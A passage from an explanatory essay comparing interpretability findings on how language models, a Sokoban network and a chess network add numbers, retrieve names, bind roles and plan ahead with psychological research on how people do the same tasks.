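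But people's reports about addition are often informative. In Siegler's earlier study, the time children took on each kind of trial largely fit the method they said they had used. Nobody has shown anything comparable for Claude's explanations, but the evidence against them is a single example from one model. Anthropic also acknowledges that the graph is incomplete, because its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. A stronger test would be to suppress the rough path or the last-digit path over many sums and check whether the model's explanation changed with its method. A model that writes out the columns before it answers is a different case, because later forward passes can read the carried 1 from the text.

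### People and models compared

The table covers sums that people do in their heads and that models answer without writing out any steps. The open models are GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and versions of Llama 3.

| | People | Open models | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Counting on, recall, or adding tens and units in turn; the method varies from trial to trial | Numbers move to the last position, where many neurons work in parallel | A rough sum and a last digit in parallel, then combined |
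| Number format | Slower with words than digits, with more reports of counting | Llama 3 uses many of the same late neurons for digits, word problems and code | Same lookup feature in sums, tables and references; no evidence for number words |
| Carrying | A separate step that takes time and attention | Apparently outside the digit circuits in Llama 3 8B; mechanism unknown | No separate step found; the rough sum seems to include the carry |
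| Errors | One too high or low after counting; a wrong fact after recall; a forgotten carry | In Llama 3 8B, often a wrong digit, even if that puts the answer far off | No evidence |
| Self-report | Often agrees with response times, but can miss a shortcut and changes with instructions | No evidence | School method, which does not match the graph; one example |

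## Do language models retrieve names from a text the way people do?

Psychologists had spent decades studying how people add before anyone looked inside a language model that could add. With names, researchers know the model's procedure in more detail than people's, at least for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, or "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect-object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object of "gave".

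At least two methods give the right answer for every sentence of this form. A reader can work out that John is the giver, so the drink must go to the other person. Or they can ignore who gives what to whom and pick the name that has appeared only once.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the procedure in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The circuit they found contains 26 of the 144 heads, and they describe its algorithm in three steps:

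1. Find the names that have appeared so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Rule out any name that has appeared more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

When the model reaches the second "John", duplicate-token heads put most of their attention on the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads detect the repetition less directly, by finding the word after the first "John", which earlier heads have marked as following "John". At the last word, "to", four inhibition heads collect this information from the second "John" and reduce the attention that three name-mover heads put on that name. The name movers then put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary", and they copy whichever name they attend to.

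Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the direct route from one part of the network to another. When they disrupted the route from the inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

The inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid and which position to avoid, and the position matters more. The position information comes from the heads that detect repetition. To show this, the researchers replaced those heads' output with output from other sentences. When the other sentences signalled a different position, the replacement did at least 88% as much damage as disrupting the inhibition heads themselves. When they had a different repeated name in the same position, it did less than 8% as much. The repetition-detecting heads therefore mainly pass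 on the repeated name's position.

Two other heads lower the score of the names they attend to, including the right one. Wang and colleagues suggest that this hedging protects the model from confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily. The last eight heads are backups, which started copying the name when the researchers disabled all three name movers. As a result, the right name's lead over the wrong one shrank by only 5%. The researchers suspect that the model learned this redundancy because its training switched off parts of the network at random.

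### How much the circuit explains

To test the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The circuit kept 87% of the right name's average lead over the wrong one. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the two heads that lower the right name's score, kept about 97%. A circuit can evidently score better on this test by leaving out heads that affect the model's answer.

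If a circuit is complete, removing heads should also affect it and the full model in similar ways. This held when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads from both. But a targeted search found sets whose removal affected the two very differently, with a gap almost as large as the model's original lead. The model apparently has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. The circuit also includes only attention heads. The researchers left the feed-forward layers intact while testing it, and when they separately disabled all but the first of these layers, the model could no longer do the task.

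The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a weakness. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her something, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The added length was not the problem, because the error rate was 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

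These errors are good evidence that the model doesn't simply work out who is giving, since an extra mention of Mary doesn't change who is giving. But the three steps don't fully describe the model. When both names are repeated, step 2 rules out both and leaves no name to output, yet the model still gave the right name the higher probability 77% of the time.

### The same task in other models

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found all the same types of head in GPT-2 medium. The one difference is that the heads that lower scores attend to every name in GPT-2 small, while one such head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. This makes it the most important single head for the task.

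They also tested whether the circuit is specific to names. In a second task, the model read about three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and had to give the colour of one of them. About 78% of the most important heads were the same in both tasks. In the colour task, though, the name movers copied colours and relied on heads that carry information about which object the question refers to. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, and the model was right only 49.6% of the time. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and the score-lowering head to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

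The researchers had to identify the wrong colours for those heads, so the model may not be able to find the answer by itself. But the rise in accuracy shows that the routine of suppressing some candidates and copying another also works outside sentences about names, which is a reason to count it as a basic step.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training. Models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used name movers, inhibition heads and heads that detect repetition. In the smallest of these, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while other heads took over that function. Each type of head contributed a fairly steady share of the effect during training, so the algorithm seems to have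 persisted even as individual heads changed function.

Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that the model is about to predict and that has already appeared in the text. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the score of the right name. In Pythia, both names are already likely when the heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that appears more often, which helps the model predict the right one. This difference is consistent with the low equivalence score that *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* reports between the two families. However, models also differ within each family. GPT-2 medium, like Pythia, has a head that lowers the score of the repeated name, and the smallest Pythia model in the comparison lacks the duplicate-token heads that the larger ones have.

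All these studies averaged over many sentences. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence and grouped the similar ones. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups, according to whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups based on the wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

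In GPT-2 small, one of the three name movers receives different information in the two groups. If the text introduces "Jack and Kelly" and Jack then gives something away, several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. If the right name comes first, as "Mary" does in "Mary and John", that mark would pick out the wrong person, and the head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. But the grouping doesn't depend on them, and it suggests that the three-step algorithm is partly an average over different methods. Average solution times similarly hid the mixture of methods that the children Siegler studied used to add.

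Franco and colleagues also gave the task to a multilingual model in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used many of the same heads in every language, but the information passing between them partly differed by language. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

### How people find a word they have already read

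Of the theories of human memory retrieval, cue-based retrieval seems to fit this task best. When readers reach a verb, they often need a noun from earlier in the sentence. According to the theory, the verb supplies cues, such as "a thing that someone can fix", and readers compare these with everything in memory at once rather than searching back through the words one by one. They usually retrieve the best match, but other items that share its features interfere.

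Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth published an influential mathematical version in 2005. In slightly simplified form, the activation of item *i* is

*A*(*i*) = *B*(*i*) + Σ *w*(*j*) · (*S* − ln *n*(*j*)), summed over the cues *j* that the item matches

Here *B*(*i*) is higher for items that the reader has met recently or often, *w*(*j*) is the weight of a cue, *S* is a constant, and *n*(*j*) is the number of items in memory that match the cue. The time to retrieve the item is

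*T*(*i*) = *F* · exp(−*A*(*i*))

where *F* is another constant. The more items share a cue, the less the cue helps any of them, and the longer retrieval takes.

Julie Van Dyke and Brian McElree tested this prediction in 2006. Their participants memorised three words, such as "table", "sink" and "truck", and then read a sentence about a boat that a man either "sailed" or "fixed". People can fix all three of the memorised things but can't sail any of them. Participants with the list in mind slowed down at "fixed" compared with "sailed", and those without a list did not. In the equation, the list raises *n* for the cue "can be fixed" from one to four. If that cue has a weight of ½, the boat's activation falls by ½ · ln 4, and retrieving it takes twice as long. (Retrieval is only part of the time it takes to read a word, so the reading time rises by much less.)

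Names also interfere with one another. In 2001 Peter Gordon and colleagues found that people had more trouble with sentences containing two names, such as "It was John that Bill saw", than with sentences containing a name and a description, such as "the barber". In 2003 McElree and colleagues reported evidence that people don't search their memory of a sentence word by word. They had people judge sentences at different moments after a verb appeared. When more words separated the verb from its noun, people were less accurate but no slower to retrieve the noun.

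The interference effects are small and vary by type of sentence. A 2017 review by Lena Jäger and colleagues put the average slowdown at about a hundredth of a second when readers had to link a verb to its subject. For some other types of sentence, the review did not find the interference that the theory predicts.

### The circuit and the theory compared

An attention head closely resembles this kind of retrieval, because it compares its query with every earlier position at once. Its weights follow a formula of the same form as the one Lewis and Vasishth's framework uses for the chance of retrieving each item. The framework uses activation divided by a measure of memory noise where the attention head uses a score. In 2021 Soo Hyun Ryu and Lewis argued that attention in GPT-2 shows interference from similar words, as the theory predicts.

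However, a person retrieves one item, sometimes the wrong one, and takes longer when other items compete with it. An attention head returns a blend of all the candidates, and competition doesn't slow it down, so interference can only show up in the model's probabilities.

The circuit's individual heads resemble cue-based retrieval more than the circuit as a whole does. A reader who uses cues from "gave" looks for someone who could receive the drink. GPT-2 small mostly finds the name by exclusion, and what it excludes is largely a position in the text. In the colour task, the model comes closer to cue-based retrieval because the name movers receive a positive cue, the object in the question.

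Repeating Mary's name should distinguish the two procedures. In Lewis and Vasishth's equation, each mention of Mary raises *B*, which should make her easier to retrieve. In GPT-2 small, an extra mention makes the right answer less likely. Researchers could ask people to complete these sentences aloud, with and without the sentence about Mary's good day, and measure how quickly and accurately they respond. Faster responses with the extra sentence would count against people using the circuit's procedure, while slower responses and occasional answers of "John" would make the resemblance to the model much more interesting.

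In 1999 Gordon and colleagues timed people on texts that begin in a similar way. In these texts, a name or pronoun refers back to a joined pair, like "Mary and John", or to one of its members. People found it easier to refer back to the pair than to either person in it. The three-step algorithm treats the names separately from the start, although the mark for "second item in a pair" may mean that GPT-2 small also represents something about the pair.

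### Induction heads and free recall

A closer comparison concerns one type of attention head, the induction head. If a text contains "light, cat, table, water" and later "light, cat", the induction head finds the earlier "cat" and raises the probability of the word that followed it, "table". This helps a model continue patterns it has seen only in the current text.

People do something similar in free recall, where they study a list of words and then say as many as they can in any order. After recalling "cat", they tend to recall a word that was near it in the list, and more often one that came after it than one that came before. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains this with a mental context that changes gradually as the words go by:

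context(*i*) = ρ · context(*i* − 1) + β · input(*i*)

The value β determines how much each new word changes the context, and ρ keeps the context's size constant. Each word becomes linked to the context just before it.

Suppose β is 0.7, so that ρ is about 0.71, and each word adds itself to the context. "Table" is then linked to a context in which "cat" has a strength of 0.7. When "water" arrives, "cat" has faded to 0.5. Recalling "cat" therefore prompts "table" most strongly and "water" less strongly. It doesn't prompt "light", because "light" came before "cat" entered the context. People do sometimes recall an earlier word next. In CMR, this happens because recalling a word also brings back some of the context in which they studied it.

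Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) showed in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* that CMR's equations can be rewritten as two simplified attention heads. The first uses the current word to find the context in which it occurred before, and the second uses that context to find the word that followed. One type of induction circuit works the same way, but uses positions instead of contexts.

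They then fitted CMR to heads in 12 language models, using texts in which a random sequence of tokens occurs twice. For the strongest induction heads, CMR matched the way attention varied with distance far better than a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable values. The average squared error was between 0.05 and 0.12 for CMR and about 1 for the bell curve. The β values that fit the heads were in a similar range to those that fit human recall. In most of the models, removing the 10% of heads most similar to CMR impaired the use of earlier text more than removing the same number at random.

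The curves match impressively well, but different procedures can produce the same curve. CMR also fitted a duplicate-token head, which attends to the repeated word itself instead of the one after it, so a good fit is not specific to induction. The rewriting applies to only one of the two known types of induction circuit. The induction heads that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small seem to be of the other type, in which an earlier head marks each word with the word before it. Ji-An and colleagues say it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in large models. CMR also updates its context one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the positions in a text together.

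### Binding words to roles

To identify the recipient from the giver, a reader has to remember who is doing what, as well as which people the text mentions. Cognitive scientists call the problem of keeping track of these roles the binding problem. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same total.

One solution is to attach each word, the filler, to its place in the structure, the role. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a way for neural networks to do this by multiplying the two. Suppose the filler "cats" is the number 2 and "dogs" is 5, while the role of subject is the vector (1, 0) and the role of object is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes 2 · (1, 0) + 5 · (0, 1) = (2, 5), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (5, 2). A network might store the sum and the difference of the two coordinates instead, which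 would give (7, −3) and (7, 3). The roles are then harder to see, but later layers can still recover them. In general, the representation is

*v* = *W* · (Σ *f*(*i*) ⊗ *r*(*i*)) + *b*

where *f*(*i*) and *r*(*i*) are the vectors for each filler and its role, ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and *W* and *b* rearrange the result.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks come to use this format without being designed to. They fitted the equation to a network's internal states, then replaced those states with the equation's output, and the network behaved almost as before. They report such structure in seven language models. They could also move a word from one role to another. After they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved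 as if the lawyer were the clever one. The equation also worked for new combinations. It predicted the representation of sentences with "scientist" as the subject even when the word had never been a subject in the sentences used for fitting.

The equation fits less well in some tests. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences with the same structure, such as "the actor will see the chef". The equation accounted for over 90% of the variation in models that specialise in representing whole sentences, but for language models they report only that it accounted for over 60%. The remaining variation could be irrelevant to roles, or it could include other ways of keeping track of them.

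Other research suggests that models do combine several ways of binding. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that when a text says where two people live, models attach matching tags to each person and their place, and that swapping the tags swaps the answers. In 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported that models often find an item's partner by its position in the text, but that this becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists. Models then also use the item's content, so that "pie" leads back to the person who loves pie. Using content in this way is closer to cue-based retrieval than avoiding the fourth word is.

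Some evidence suggests that people's brains also keep roles apart. In 2015 Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene scanned people who were reading sentences such as "the truck hit the ball". Activity in one part of the left temporal lobe carried information about who or what did the hitting, and activity in a neighbouring part carried information about who or what was hit. This supports the idea that people store fillers by role, but it doesn't show that they combine fillers with roles by Smolensky's multiplication.

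### Algorithm, representation or resemblance

Some of this similarity may come from the task. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that symbolic structure describes the problem that people and networks both have to solve, which is Marr's computational level, while the continuous processes of a neural network better explain how they solve it. Any system that can tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" has to register which animal is the subject, so it is not surprising that both people and models do.

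The results on binding go somewhat further, because they concern how the network represents sentences, not just what it needs to know. The equation's success with new combinations is evidence that the network did not learn "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. If people also build sentences from reusable fillers and roles, then they and the network share a representation in outline, but we would still know little about the steps that use it. GPT-2 small can usually name the recipient through a circuit that depends on repetition and position, with no known part that represents the giver.

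Induction heads and CMR may share an algorithm, but so far this is plausible only for one type of circuit and at a coarse level of detail. The case for names is weaker. Attention and human retrieval both seem to compare cues with many candidates at once, but the circuit does this to exclude a repeated name, while people, according to the theory, do it to find a suitable one. The two procedures are the same only under a description as general as "compare a cue with everything stored and return the best match", which would also fit a search engine.

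## Do networks plan ahead the way people do?

Planning involves something that hasn't happened yet, such as the rhyme at the end of an unwritten line or a checkmate two turns away. GPT-2 small doesn't need to plan to complete the sentence about Mary and John, because the name is already in the text. A language model that writes one token at a time could still plan, just as people speak one word at a time but often know where a sentence is going.

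### Planning and prediction

A system plans if it represents a goal before reaching it and this representation causes the steps that lead to the goal. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn this into two conditions for language models. In forward planning, an early representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose words that lead up to that word. For example, a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning only, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

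Both conditions are about causes, so probes alone can't establish either. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that when two language models generated random samples, probes of their internal states could partly predict the tokens they were about to write, though much less well for tokens further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen point out that such predictions don't require a plan. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many later numbers from its current state, even if the model only ever adds two.

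### Choosing "a" or "an"

To write "an accountant", a model needs some information about the noun before it writes the article. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". When the right article was "a", every model chose it more than 80% of the time. When it was "an", only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, chose it that often, and the two smallest always wrote "a". The smaller models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a similar task, they worked out that one dog remained but wrote "there are 1 dog".

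In the largest model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". Switching off such features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the features for the planned noun seem to act partly through separate features that favour "a" or "an". This meets both conditions, though the model plans only two words ahead.

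In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found longer plans in computer code. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 60 programming tasks that it could solve. By their criteria, it planned in 13 tasks, improvised in 11, and fitted neither description in the other 36. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the instruction for this contains a 1. A feature for that 1 was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the 1 never appeared.

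Without instruction tuning, the model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, features for a right and a wrong continuation were active together, and suppressing those for the wrong one produced the correct formula. The untuned model could evidently plan, but it sometimes followed the wrong plan.

People also need part of the noun before they can choose between "a" and "an". Victoria Fromkin's collection of slips of the tongue includes a speaker who meant to say "an eating marathon" and said "a meeting arathon". The article matched the sound that came next rather than the intended word. This suggests that people choose the article very late, based on the next sound. In Qwen3, by contrast, features for the noun itself influence the choice.

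### The rabbit couplet

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

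When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the ending changed too, and the comparison introduced by "like" disappeared. A separate graph for the word "like" also led back to the "rabbit" features. The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, injecting "green" changed "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, changing the features anywhere but the line break had no effect.

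This is strong evidence of both forward and backward planning in some poems. The evidence is weaker on how often the model plans, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The injected word also didn't always fit well. In a poem about a bot named Claude, one new line was "who tried to be helpful and green". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Claude's weights are not public.

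### Couplets in open models

Nainani and colleagues gave the line about the carrot to Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme is as good as Claude's, but they found no sign of a plan. Some features responded to sounds like the end of "grab it" and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to". Features that favoured "habit" affected the output only at the last word. But the researchers looked for features that point to one particular later word, so they could have missed a plan for a sound.

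Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that represent sounds. The largest Qwen3 model they tested rhymed about 60% of the time. When they weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, and had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the different words in the altered line did little to prepare for the new ending. Near the end of the second line, the model seems to retrieve the rhyme it needs from the first line.

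Maar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model towards a new rhyme, they took the average difference between its states after lines with two different rhymes and added it at the end of the first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what was left. In every model, the completion belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. They concluded that even models with 1 billion parameters plan forwards and backwards.

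The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Many people would complete "bathed in a golden" with "light" without seeing the first line, and the model might have selected "light" only a few words before writing it. Under Maar and colleagues' test, that would count as backward planning, as would a plan formed at the line break. In Gemma 2 9B, they traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads that mainly affect the output towards the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen also found features in their larger models that prepare short phrases such as "in the night". Small models may therefore prepare the last few words without planning the whole line.

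The studies also differ on where models keep the rhyme. A model that has chosen an ending could store it at the line break, as Claude does, while one that hasn't can keep looking back at the last word of the first line. To test which happens, Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) used pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the model's state from one line into the other, either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how many of the new second lines rhymed with the line the state came from.

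| Model | State copied at the last word | State copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all the largest models, but of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B clearly relied on it there. In that model, the influence on the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break about halfway through the network, and five attention heads carried most of it. The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of lines. The other models may still rely on the line break despite their low percentages, since an unchanged last word could override whatever the researchers put there.

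Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma 2 9B. Neither result shows that these models have chosen a word by the line break, because they may have stored only the sound "-ight". Claude had features for the specific words "rabbit" and "habit".

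*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B show the same pattern as Claude. In one poem that stopped just before its final rhyme, injecting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from about one in 20 million to 46%, but only at the last token. A revised version explains that the same injection has no effect at the line break. Since the rhyme was the only word left to write, the result fits improvisation better than planning.

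### How far ahead speakers prepare

Speakers usually begin before they have prepared a whole sentence. In 1996 Antje Meyer had people describe pairs of pictures with phrases such as "the arrow and the bag" while they heard a distracting word. A distracting word related in meaning to either noun delayed the start of the phrase, but similarity in sound had an effect only for the first noun. People had apparently chosen both nouns before they spoke but had prepared the sound of only the first. In 2000 Zenzi Griffin and Kathryn Bock found that speakers describing a scene looked at each thing a little under a second before naming it.

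How far ahead people prepare also depends on time pressure. In 2002 Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets asked people to say the answers to sums aloud. With harder sums, people started speaking later but didn't speak more slowly, so they seemed to have worked out the whole answer first. When they had to begin before a deadline, harder sums slowed their speech as well, because they were still calculating while they talked.

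Claude planned "rabbit" seven words ahead, further than Meyer's speakers had prepared sounds. But a rhyme gives people a reason to think about a later word's sound, and a poet has time to try several endings, so experiments on ordinary speech are weak evidence of whether people write couplets as Claude does. The couplet studies tested only models. A direct comparison would require giving people the same first lines and detecting when they settle on an ending.

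### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how one network plays the game. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal state from one move to the next. It learned from rewards, and nobody programmed a search procedure into it.

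The network stores its plan as a set of maps of the board, which the researchers call path channels. Each basic map covers one direction. A high value on a square in the "down" map means that when a box reaches that square, the network will push it down. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, the "down" map is high on the first two squares of the route and the "right" map is high on the next two.

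At first the network marks only a few squares near the boxes and targets. It then extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that continue a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so routes usually turn only when they can't go straight. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase its last few steps so another route can replace them. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

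Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Editing the maps for box movements changed the network's move as intended 86.3% of the time. When the researchers cut the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. After they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 puzzle, although it had trained on 10-by-10 boards.

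This is more convincing than most evidence of planning in language models, because the researchers can explain how the plan grows as well as where it is. The network searches by generating routes, abandoning some and settling on one, but it extends many routes at once instead of trying them in turn. It has no separate measure of a route's length. It tends to settle on short routes because they are the first to connect a box with a target.

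Extra computing time improves the network's plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and gets longer and better over the first few steps. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more computation before it has to push a box. Arthur Guez and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network of this design solved 4.7% more puzzles if it processed the opening position ten times before moving.

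### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that proposes a move in one forward pass. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can look for information about a future move on the square where the piece will land.

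In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal state at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. The researchers tested this with activation patching. In each puzzle, they replaced the network's state at one square at a time with the state from a slightly changed version of the puzzle that had a different best move. Replacing the state at the square where White's second move lands, such as h4 here, had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the equivalent drop was from 50% to about 37%.

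One attention head often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting just one of its attention weights to zero had a large effect in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy. The results show that Leela can look ahead in difficult positions, but not that it always does, because the researchers selected puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

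Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the evidence for the seventh was weak. When a position offered an alternative line of play, disturbing the squares of one line often made Leela switch to the other, so the network seems to consider more than one possibility. The mechanism also depends on the position, and the head that carries information back matters most when the opponent captures a piece that has just moved.

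Leela can also find the right plan and fail to follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a version of the logit lens to read the network's preferred move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the network finally chose another. The later moves of the winning line were still represented in the network, and interfering with them still affected the winning move's probability. An investigator who had found only this look-ahead circuit would therefore have predicted the wrong move in all 8,648 puzzles. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and the network's late layers tend to favour safer play. When the researchers reduced the weight that a late layer gave to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

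### People at the board

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud as they chose a move. Grandmasters chose better moves than strong amateurs but did not look much further ahead. In a version of four-in-a-row, a simpler game, more expert players do seem to plan further ahead. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found this in 2023 by fitting a search model to people's moves.

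These depths aren't directly comparable to Leela's seven moves, because a probe detects any trace of a future move, while people who think aloud report the moves they consciously consider. De Groot's players also returned to the same move several times and followed it further each time. Leela's network can't do this within a single forward pass. The Sokoban network could in principle, since it keeps revising its plan between moves.

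People also prune their search, even where a route is open. In 2012 Quentin Huys and colleagues had people plan short sequences of moves that won or lost money. They tended to reject any sequence that began with a large loss, even if it led to a larger gain. Leela makes a similar mistake in the chess puzzles it gets wrong, where it avoids sacrifices. Huys and colleagues proposed that people stop searching when they reach the loss. Leela represents the moves beyond the loss but then chooses a safer option, so it may make the same mistake by a different procedure.

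Extra thinking time helps people, as it helps the Sokoban network. In a 2012 study by Jerad Moxley and colleagues, the moves that chess players chose after up to five minutes of thought were better on average than the first moves they mentioned, for experts and weaker players alike. Evan Russek and colleagues reported in 2022 that online players thought longer when further thought was more likely to improve their move. The network's pacing in Sokoban may be a simple form of this adjustment.

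Researchers have therefore looked inside networks for early representations of a goal, alternatives, pruning and the effects of extra time, and have found some version of each. The studies of Sokoban and chess did not test whether a network returns to a line of play to examine it more deeply, or whether its plans get shorter when it has to do something else at the same time. They also did not compare which lines people and a network considered in the same positions, and where each stopped pursuing them.

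## Can comparing circuits replace inference from complexity profiles?

Psychologists time people because they can't watch the steps in between. Researchers who study networks can watch those steps and change them, as they did with Leela's future moves and the Sokoban network's routes. Someone might conclude that complexity profiles are a makeshift, to be dropped once circuits are available. The argument would run like this:

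1. Different algorithms can have the same complexity profile.
2. A circuit includes the states between input and output, and researchers can change those states to find out what they do.
3. So comparing circuits can separate algorithms that comparing profiles can't.
4. If one method can do everything another can, and more, it can replace the other.

Researchers who want to know whether a network and a person use the same algorithm should stop comparing complexity profiles and compare circuits instead.

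The first premise is true. A serial search and a parallel search with shared effort can have the same curve, and extra frequencies can hide the difference between the clock and pizza algorithms. The second premise is true of networks if researchers restrict the maps they use to read a state. A few well-chosen swaps can then show whether a network carries forward *a* + *b* or *b* + *c*, even though the two might take equally long.

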